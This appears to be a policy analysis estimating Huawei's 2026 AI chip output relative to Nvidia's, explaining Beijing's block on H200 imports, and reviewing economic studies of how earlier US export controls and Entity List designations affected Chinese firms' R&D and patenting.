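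Analysts disagree about whether SMIC also limits the number of chips. Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that it would soon have more than enough capacity, and that a small share of it could supply over a million Ascend dies. The yield example above supports their view. Huawei plans to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which need 1.5 million working dies, or about 30,000 wafers at a 35% yield. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month by 2026, so the 950PR would use about 4% of a year's capacity. Tom's Hardware describes a plan that implies a starting capacity of only 20,000 wafers a month, which would raise the share to about 12%.

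But Huawei's planned output of 950PRs falls well short of demand, even though that version probably doesn't use HBM. Wafers may be less plentiful than the example suggests, because SMIC's newest process may make up only a small part of its advanced capacity, or its yields may be worse. Packaging may also be slow, and ordinary memory has become expensive. HBM is therefore probably the tightest limit on Huawei's best chips, but not the only limit on its total output.

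In the long term, Huawei plans to get past SMIC's density limit by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, so Huawei can buy them. Huawei says its first folded phone chip, from 2026, has 54% more transistors for its area. AI chips are much harder to stack because large dies are more likely to contain defects. At the defect rate used earlier, both layers would work in about half of two-layer stacks made from the phone die, but in only 1% or 2% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei doesn't expect to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia plans to sell stacked chips, made on a denser process, in 2028.

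### Running out of foreign memory

Huawei's current output depends on HBM that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 controls took effect. Patel and colleagues estimate that these companies obtained 13 million stacks, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the supply was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remainder in 2026.

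The main domestic replacement for foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would come from CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory. CXMT's yield on HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's recent chips, is 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to unnamed people quoted in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. A fault in one of the eight or more layers of an HBM stack can ruin the whole stack, so a moderate improvement in the success rate per layer would raise CXMT's output a great deal. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, a 25% yield would mean that 84% of layers succeeded, while a 70% yield would mean 96%.

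CXMT planned to begin limited HBM3E production by the end of 2026 despite these losses. The Standard's sources add that CXMT's memory performed more like the previous generation in tests. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese manufacturer could make HBM in volume as of November. A smaller company, XMC, has been building a production line since early 2024 but has not confirmed any output.

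CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. It earned 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory, which has become scarce around the world. Every wafer it moves to HBM at a 25% yield is one it could have sold as ordinary memory at a very high margin. If CXMT considered only its own profits, it might wait, even though Huawei and the government would prefer it to hurry.

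### How 1.5 million chips become 4%

Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on the memory available for each type of chip. The last column of the table is the number of chips multiplied by the H100-equivalents per chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, eked out with smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
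| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia will ship an estimated 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average 6.6 times as powerful, so Huawei's total computing power is about 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is only 6%. The real share is probably smaller, because these figures are based on peak speeds.

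The number of Ascend chips rises by almost 90% between 2025 and 2026, but their computing power rises by only about 55%, because half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs. More than two fifths of the 2026 computing power depends on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that Huawei can't legally replace. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic, given that CXMT was only starting limited production of its newest type in the autumn, but removing those chips would lower Huawei's share only from 3.8% to 3.3%.

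### Scenarios for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT increases the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028, that Huawei gets 65% of the resulting HBM, and that XMC adds a tenth as much as CXMT.

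Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would still rise about eightfold from 2026. The fall from 4% to 1% comes mostly from leaving out the stockpile, smuggling and chips with cheaper memory. If Huawei also made 750,000 960PRs in 2028, its total would be about 1.8 million, or just under 2% of Nvidia's.

By 2028, however, Huawei's shortage of memory would explain less of the gap. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic with each gigabyte. By 2028 the memory advantage would shrink to 11 times, while the advantage per gigabyte would grow to nine times. More memory would then help Huawei less than it does now. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory speed instead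 of arithmetic, Huawei's 2028 share without smuggling is higher, but still only 3.2%.

The 2030 scenario is deliberately generous to China. It assumes that China makes 2 million memory wafers a month, when the highest other estimate is 1.4 million, and that 30% of them are used for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Epoch AI had to guess that the Ascend 980 would perform 16,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. That would normally mean 8,000 trillion at 8 bits, and Huawei has since announced 7,200 trillion, so the new roadmap doesn't suggest that the scenario is too pessimistic.

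Other forecasters have disagreed widely about the number of chips and much less about Huawei's share of computing power.

| Forecast | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | Not given |
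| Huawei's reported plan, in Gulf News | About 300,000 910Cs | 700,000 | Not given |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% in 2026 |

Patel and colleagues underestimated how many chips Huawei would make in 2026 because they thought memory slower than HBM was unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei went on to use it in half of its output. They were closer in predicting that CXMT could supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, as Epoch AI now estimates that there is enough Chinese-made HBM for 240,000. McGuire was arguing against selling Nvidia's H200 to China, and his case is stronger if Huawei is weak. But Huawei itself has acknowledged that it can't make enough chips for the Chinese market.

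His figures for 2027 may be a little low, because he made them before Huawei brought the 960DT forward and assumed that it would sell only 950s that year. If half of its chips were 960s, with twice the performance, the 2% in his high case would become 3%.

### Rising revenue from a small share

Huawei expects its AI chips to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. Tom's Hardware, which reports both forecasts, says Chinese fabs can barely keep up with demand.

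All of this is consistent with a share of 4%. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 a chip, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would be worth about $236 billion, 20 times Huawei's revenue. Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, so a company could supply most of their purchases and still have a small share of the world's compute.

Revenue can also rise because scarcity pushes up prices. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers had raised prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive, according to The Standard. But Huawei's revenue averages $8,000 per chip across 1.5 million chips, far below the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. The 950PR is presumably much cheaper, and Huawei keeps some chips for its own cloud business, so the average doesn't show what a customer pays for Huawei's best chip.

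### More effort, and still behind

Huawei's incentives differ from those of the Chinese developers who buy its chips, because export controls raised the developers' costs but protected Huawei from competition with Nvidia in China. Huawei can profit there from a chip that would sell poorly if buyers could also get Nvidia's B300. Its investment is therefore good evidence that export controls can make a domestic supplier try harder, but much weaker evidence that they don't discourage AI developers.

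The gap remains because Nvidia and its suppliers are also investing heavily, with better tools. To match Nvidia's output by 2030, Huawei would need an annual growth factor about 2.3 times Nvidia's for four years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's computing power to roughly double each year until 2028. If that pace continued, Huawei's would have to grow almost fivefold each year. Huawei's computing power grew by about half in 2026, with the help of a foreign stockpile that is about to run out.

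The gap is also visible between individual data centres. Huawei has installed many of its latest chips at one of the largest data centres in China, in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. That data centre has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI figures in the Hindustan Times.

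## Why did Beijing block Nvidia chips that Washington had approved?

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had approved for export there. The Chinese government kept most H200s out. Officials did not publicly explain why, but the decision fits China's policy of building up its own chipmakers, which predates the US controls.

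Chinese companies tried to buy as many H200s as they could get, but their own government stopped them. This suggests that a shortage of chips was not the only thing holding Chinese AI back.

### The H20 is banned, allowed and refused

The Trump administration banned the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. During those three months, smugglers brought at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. In August the administration approved H20 exports in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Diplomat's *Is It Too Late for the US to Change Its Chip Strategy* (2025) describes the aim as keeping China tied to American technology.

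Chinese regulators then summoned Tencent, ByteDance and other companies to question their H20 purchases and raise information security concerns, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*. In mid-September they reportedly told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s. By October, customs teams were inspecting shipments at major ports, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*. The inspectors were also looking for smuggled chips, so Beijing was acting against one of the ways Chinese developers got around the American rules.

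China gave up fairly little by refusing the H20, which has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory.

### From two million orders to a few deliveries

Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025. Within weeks, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. That comes to about $54 billion, equal to most of the leading Chinese technology companies' capital spending in 2025. The buyers clearly wanted the chips, though some may have ordered more than they needed because they expected rationing.

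The US Commerce Department published its conditions for H200 exports to China on 13 January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, they included independent testing in the United States, checks on buyers, a 25% tariff, and a limit on exports to China of half the number sold to American customers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *New AI Chip Export Policy* that if officials applied the rule faithfully, they would probably block most sales.

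On the same day, Chinese officials told technology companies not to buy H200s unless necessary. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* gives university research laboratories as an example of an exception. That week, customs authorities told their agents that the chips were not permitted. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now". The two governments' conditions also conflicted, according to Jordamøn's newsletter post *Two Can Play at That Game* (2026). Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to keep their Nvidia purchases for operations abroad.

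Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Beijing relented a little in July, planning to let Alibaba and a few others buy limited numbers if they could explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

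ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer. But regulators wanted most of the licensed chips to go to Hong Kong, which lacks the electrical power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 were sitting there by November.

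On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had negotiated for the sales, had resigned the week before, and Washington had just released its rule on remote access.

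The table compares the numbers at each stage. The first two come from Commerce Department records reported by Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Both also count a similar AMD chip. The last is an estimate based on Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales, assuming they were all H200s at $27,000 each.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to export, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
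| Washington approved | 880,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Beijing's reported ceiling on H200 imports, July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | about 90,000 |

Washington approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to export, and only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 meant for Alibaba. Even if Beijing had let in everything Washington approved, Chinese companies would still have been short of chips.

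But the chips in Hong Kong would have helped a great deal. They have the computing power of about 600,000 H100s, or two thirds that of all the Ascend chips Huawei expects to ship in 2026. Analysts' estimates of China's total compute that year range from 2.8 million to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, so the stockpile would have added between an eighth and a fifth to the total.

Chinese developers were willing to pay high prices for H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allowed them to buy, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

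Since January 2026, Beijing has been partly responsible for the high cost of compute in China. This makes the later evidence on discouragement harder to interpret, because a developer that gives up in 2026 may be responding to its own government's import policy as well as to Washington's controls.

### Why refuse scarce chips?

When Chinese customs blocked the H200, the people briefed on the decision could not tell whether officials wanted to protect domestic chipmakers, were still making up their minds, or hoped to gain something in talks with Washington. But David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said China was rejecting the chips because it wanted "semiconductor independence", according to MyInd's *China is rejecting Nvidia’s H200 AI Chips, pushing for self-reliance*.

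Chinese policy statements support Sacks. According to the China analyst Bill Bishop, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China must build its own AI hardware and software (interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Bill Bishop on why selling H20 chips to China is strategically naive*, 2025). The South China Morning Post opinion article *China's caution about Nvidia's advanced chips only prudent* defended the boycott as China's version of "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few key technologies.

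Beijing had a practical reason for caution, because Washington could still ban the H200 after approving it. Washington had already banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months. A company that built its software around Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite that software if the supply stopped.

The terms Beijing set in July are consistent with protecting Chinese chipmakers. Beijing wanted companies to use imported H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Chinese chips for running finished models. Suppose Chinese developers want 100 units of compute this year, 40 for training and 60 for running models, and Chinese factories can make 50. Under a complete ban, developers would have only those 50 units. If they could import the 40 they need for training, they would have 90, and the factories would still sell everything they make.

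A government might still prefer the ban if it expected protection to make the domestic industry grow faster. In this invented example, domestic output grows by 40% a year with imports of 40 units and 60% a year without them.

| Year | Compute available with imports | Compute available under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 |
| 2 | 110 | 80 |
| 3 | 138 | 128 |
| 4 | 177 | 205 |
| 5 | 232 | 328 |

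Under the ban, developers are worse off for the first three years and better off from the fourth. By the fifth year, they have also received more compute in total than they would have without the ban. If protection didn't raise the growth rate at all, developers would be 40 units worse off every year.

Protection from Nvidia can help China's chip industry grow faster. Investors will put more money into factories if they don't expect Nvidia to take the customers back. Engineers who have to use Chinese chips also help improve the chips' software. But Huawei is short of memory, not customers, so the ban will probably do more to improve that software than to increase chip production, at least for the next few years.

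Chinese officials may also have underestimated how much blocking the chips would hold back Chinese AI developers. Michael Frank, who runs a geopolitical risk analysis company, visited China in 2025 and told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that AI researchers there felt they could get about 80% of the performance they would otherwise have had. Engineers quoted in the same article complained that domestic chips overheated, crashed and lacked software support. By July 2026, when it began to make exceptions, Beijing seems to have accepted that developers needed more foreign chips to train their best models.

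### Funds, purchasing rules and other chip designers

The import block was part of an older policy. China launched its main programme for the chip industry in 2014 and 2015 and has since put about $150 billion of public money into it, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The programme aimed for Chinese suppliers to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips by 2025, but they met about 30%. In 2020 Xi told government and industry to replace foreign technology with Chinese products, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. The programme's launch and Xi's instruction both came before the US export controls of October 2022, although Washington had already restricted Huawei by 2020.

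After the first controls, Beijing added money and stricter purchasing rules. In May 2024 it launched a third national chip fund of $47.5 billion, which Jordamøn says has invested in the foundry SMIC and Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. The largest technology companies invested more than that in 2025 alone, but private companies have less reason to finance factories that may lose money for years. China began this series of funds in 2014, before the controls, so the controls could explain the third fund's size or urgency but not why China had such funds.

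The purchasing rules affect customers more directly. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. By late 2025 authorities had told state-owned data centres to stop using Nvidia's chips, and some centres were removing chips they had already installed. Jordamøn adds that Shanghai and other cities require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. Local governments also subsidise electricity for data centres whose Chinese chips use more power.

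Officials have even intervened in how SMIC allocates its production to try to give Huawei priority, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Giving Huawei priority helps the strongest Chinese chip designer but leaves less capacity for others that need the same factories. MetaX, a Shanghai company, gets around the shortage by designing chips for older production lines and joining two or more small chips together.

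Huawei's Chinese rivals are still small. Cambricon, a specialist AI chip company, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, and McGuire puts its best chip at 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100. If Cambricon met that target with its best chip, its output would equal about 77,000 H100s, less than a tenth of Huawei's. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips. CSIS says supporters claim the chip matches Nvidia's H20, in which case T-Head's deliveries would equal about 15,000 H100s. Baidu, which designs the Kunlun chips, is one of at least nine Chinese companies that have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips.

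The state can help Chinese chip designers by finding them customers. In December 2025, Chinese regulators considered allowing H200 imports only for companies that also bought Chinese chips such as Huawei's or Cambricon's, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Alibaba and Baidu can also use the chips they design in their own large cloud businesses, which gives them some protection against both US and Chinese restrictions.

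### Would selling more chips have kept China dependent?

Huang has long argued that the controls backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry, which might eventually challenge American dominance. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had a commercial interest, since by his account Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95% to zero.

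The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a similar case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It argued that sales would take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research and keep Chinese AI developers reliant on American technology. It opposed the 25% fee for the same reason, because the fee makes American chips less competitive.

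McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the White House, replies that China was already committed to self-reliance. In CFR's *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, he points to China's five-year plans and to Made in China 2025, the industrial strategy it launched in 2015. He calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. On this view, China would have taken the chips and kept building its own chip industry.

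His colleague Michael Horowitz went further in CFR's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* (2025), claiming that attempts to flood China's market and drive out domestic investment had failed in every other product category for decades. But despite years of government pressure to buy domestic AI chips, Chinese companies overwhelmingly bought Nvidia's until Washington restricted sales.

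The dates support McGuire's account of the government, while Chinese customers' behaviour partly supports Huang's. CSIS reports that chip users were reluctant to adopt domestic products until the controls made foreign supply look unreliable. Chinese companies had about 10% to 15% of their home market for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened, and 35% in 2025. Much of that growth was probably in tools for older kinds of chip, which the American rules largely did not restrict. Customers may have feared future controls, but government orders and better Chinese products also influenced them.

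The controls thus seem to have given Chinese companies a reason to go along with a goal their government already had. Without the controls, more developers would probably have stayed with Nvidia for longer. But selling again would not necessarily restore the old dependence. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written after the H20 reversal, agrees with Huang that the controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, but says the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with Beijing's aims. The H200 block supports this view, since it showed that by 2026 Beijing was prepared to stop companies from buying chips they badly wanted.

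McGuire's prediction about Beijing has not held up as well. In December 2025 he wrote that refusing the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, because China needed all the compute it could get. Washington then offered a chip six times as powerful, and Beijing blocked that too. Beijing may have been holding out for something better, and one expert writing alongside McGuire in *Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips* warned that China could demand Blackwell chips next. But leaving 600,000 usable chips in Hong Kong while Chinese developers run short sacrifices a lot for bargaining leverage, and protecting domestic chipmakers explains the block better.

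## What do studies of earlier export controls find?

Most studies of earlier American export controls find that Chinese companies afterwards spent at least as much on research as they would have without the controls. The studies disagree about whether the companies produced more or better inventions.

A rise in spending after an export control doesn't by itself show that the control caused it. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, report that Huawei spent 101.5 billion yuan on research and development (R&D) in 2018, the year before Washington put it on the Entity List, and 161.5 billion in 2022. But growth in its R&D spending slowed from 19% a year between 2015 and 2018 to 12% a year over the next four years. We can't tell from these figures alone whether Huawei would have spent more or less without the listing.

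Economists usually estimate the effect of an export control with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much restricted companies changed after the control and subtract the change in similar unrestricted companies over the same period. The result is the effect of the control only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

### Goods restricted in 2007

In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The rule applied if the seller knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put the goods to military use. A draft had covered 77 customs categories, but officials dropped 18 of them after public comments and a review.

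*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups among about 10,400 Chinese manufacturers between 2000 and 2013. The first group had imported goods from the 59 controlled categories before 2007. The comparison group had imported only goods that officials later dropped. The table gives the change in the first group relative to the comparison group.

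| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The percentages are rough. Total patenting seems to have risen by less than either of its two parts, which couldn't happen with simple percentages, probably because the data were transformed to include companies with no patents. The R&D figure combines companies that started doing research with companies that expanded it, so it doesn't mean that a typical importer raised its R&D budget by half.

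The results also depend somewhat on the method. When Liu and colleagues paired each restricted company with a very similar unrestricted one, the increases in patents and inventors remained statistically significant, but the increase in R&D did not, so it could be due to chance. Another method gave a significant increase in R&D but not in total patents. All the estimates were positive.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods reacted more narrowly. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361%, with no significant rise in other patents. That increase was only from about 2 related applications a year per 100 suppliers to about 9. The researchers also had to identify suppliers from tax invoices from 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that invented a replacement and then won customers with it could therefore be counted as having been a supplier all along, which would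 exaggerate the effect.

### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts named companies, which can lose American research partners as well as American goods. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found that listing reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one. They compared companies listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sectors that had similar patenting histories.

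The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed companies without such partners applied for more patents overall. The decline was also smaller among companies in the top tenth of their industry for past patents. Some of the decline may simply be because companies that expect to sell less abroad have less reason to patent their inventions there.

Most studies of research spending find an increase. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, estimate that listing raised R&D intensity (R&D spending relative to company size) by 16.58% in the following year. They attribute the increase to subsidies, changes in inventories and more risk-taking. But they find little or no improvement in innovation output, and in some cases a decline.

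*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports that R&D and patent applications rose, mainly among companies with strong competitors and high production costs. This fits the idea that a company keeps investing if its domestic rivals do, even when its costs rise.

Hayakawa and Yang doubt that R&D rose at all. They found no significant change in a company's R&D spending in the year it was listed, but its total assets fell by about 6%. If a company's R&D spending stays the same while its assets fall, its R&D intensity rises. However, a 6% fall in assets would raise R&D intensity by only about 6%, well under half of the increase that Hu and colleagues found. One of Hu and colleagues' estimates also shows a rise in R&D spending, although Hayakawa and Yang object that it doesn't allow for how American officials choose which companies to list.

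Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Yu, Wang and Zhang found in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* that controls reduced innovation in the short run, partly by lowering R&D spending, but pushed companies to innovate in the long run. State-owned companies and those that relied heavily on imports suffered most.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on solvency, a measure of whether a company can pay its debts, and the researchers conclude that listing usually doesn't drive companies out of business. But the sample excluded listed companies with less than three years of accounts after listing, so it would miss any that closed quickly.

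These losses are much larger than the 6% fall in assets that Hayakawa and Yang report, probably in part because the two studies define a restricted company differently. Hayakawa and Yang count every publicly traded company in a listed company's group, including some that the US government never named. Albertson and colleagues study the named companies themselves, several years after listing. They acknowledge that a listed company may set up a related one to get around the restrictions, in which case some of the revenue it loses could still go to the same owners through the related company.

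### Suppliers and competitors

When a Chinese company goes on the list, other Chinese companies can take over the business its American suppliers lose. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a draft they describe as very preliminary, found that Chinese suppliers' share prices rose in the days around their customers being added to the list. The suppliers' profits later grew, and they spent more on research. Companies that were not on the list but imported the same goods from the United States also spent more on research, perhaps because they feared being added next.

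*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) looks at the same relationships from the American side. Listed Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from suppliers in other countries. The American suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5%, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. Their revenue and employment fell too, but they did not significantly cut capital spending. Controls can therefore cost the leader money that it might have spent on research.

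The American suppliers also dropped many Chinese customers that were not on the list, for fear that these would pass goods on to listed companies. Comparing listed with unlisted companies therefore understates the damage from losing suppliers, as well as any increase in research that companies made in response.

| Study | Companies and years | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007; 2000–2013 | Importers of goods dropped from the draft rule | R&D up 49%, patents up 41% |
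| Cao and colleagues | Companies listed in 2013–2019; patents filed after 2006 | Unlisted companies with similar patent histories | Patents down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers; 2013–2022 | Unlisted manufacturers | R&D intensity up 17%, little or negative effect on output |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturers and technology companies; 2015–2022 | Unlisted companies with similar productivity and subsidies | No significant change in R&D, subsidies up 23% |
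| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Publicly traded companies; 2017–2022 | Unlisted companies | R&D and patents up |
| Yu and colleagues | Publicly traded companies affected by listings; 2010–2017 | Unaffected companies | Innovation down at first, encouraged later |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed companies, public and private; 2012–2024 | Unlisted companies in the same industries | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33% |
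| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Publicly traded listed companies, their suppliers and importers of the same goods; listings up to 2023 | Other publicly traded companies | R&D and patents up |
| Crosignani and colleagues | American suppliers of restricted Chinese companies; up to three years after the restriction | Similar American companies | Lower revenue, profitability and employment |

In the table, "listed" means on the Entity List.

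### Why do the results conflict?

Some of the findings are compatible because R&D spending measures effort and patents measure results. A company that used to buy a part from an American supplier may now spend a large research budget developing its own version of that existing part. Its R&D spending rises, but its inventions are less original. This would explain why Hu and colleagues found more spending without more output.

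Patent counts are a poor guide to quality. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese patents had become narrower and less innovative over time, which weakens studies that only count applications. Liu and colleagues partly address this by showing that the number of patents granted also rose after 2007, while Cao and colleagues use citations.

But the studies also disagree about the same measure. Hayakawa and Yang mention two studies, by Anwar and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, that found more innovation among listed companies, whereas Cao and colleagues found less. The choice of comparison group probably matters, because American officials tend to list successful companies in advanced industries. In Liu, Ruan and Zheng's data, listed companies spent an average of 684 million yuan a year on R&D, more than three times as much as the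 other companies.

Successful companies may already be growing faster than the companies they are compared with. If one company's research budget grows by 20% a year and another's by 10%, the first budget will grow by 9% relative to the second in one year and 19% in two, even if the Entity List has no effect. In a study that doesn't correct for this, the existing difference in growth will look like a response to the controls. Cao and colleagues match companies on their past characteristics, as do Hayakawa and Yang, and neither study finds an increase in its main measure. The 2007 study avoids some of the problem because officials chose goods, not companies, but the choice wasn't random, since they considered military usefulness and whether buyers could get the goods elsewhere.

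Subsidies make it harder to tell whether the studies measure the companies' own effort or the state's. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to listed companies rose by about 23%, mainly for those facing the strictest licensing policy. If the extra money went into research while total R&D spending stayed the same, the companies were paying for less of it themselves. A company could then be discouraged without its R&D budget falling, because the state had made up the difference. China's total effort, though, would not have fallen.

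What a company loses also matters. A company that loses a replaceable part can redesign its product or find another supplier, but one that loses a research partner also loses knowledge it would have used to adapt. This may be why patenting rose among the importers of 2007 and fell among companies that had worked with American inventors.

### Does this apply to frontier AI?

Importers affected by the 2007 controls could often do without the goods they lost. They bought far less of the controlled goods, but their sales fell by only 3.4% relative to the comparison group. Computing power is much more important to an AI developer. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away customers when it ran short.

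The 2007 importers don't seem to have replaced the lost goods with imports from other countries, since those imports fell too. Chinese suppliers may have filled part of the gap, or the importers may have managed with less. AI developers and chipmakers would find either harder, because Huawei will ship less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and ASML has no rival in the most advanced lithography. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML's less advanced machines as an example of substitution. China bought more of them after Washington restricted American chipmaking technology, until the Dutch government restricted them too.

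When a good has no alternatives, companies that use it face higher costs, but a company that learns to make a successful replacement can earn more. The suppliers in the 2007 study are therefore more like Huawei and the memory maker CXMT than like DeepSeek. Even for suppliers, more research doesn't guarantee success, as Huawei's small output shows.

A manufacturer that can't import a part can usually still do research, but AI developers need chips for their research too. In this respect, losing access to chips is more like losing American co-inventors, which reduced patenting.

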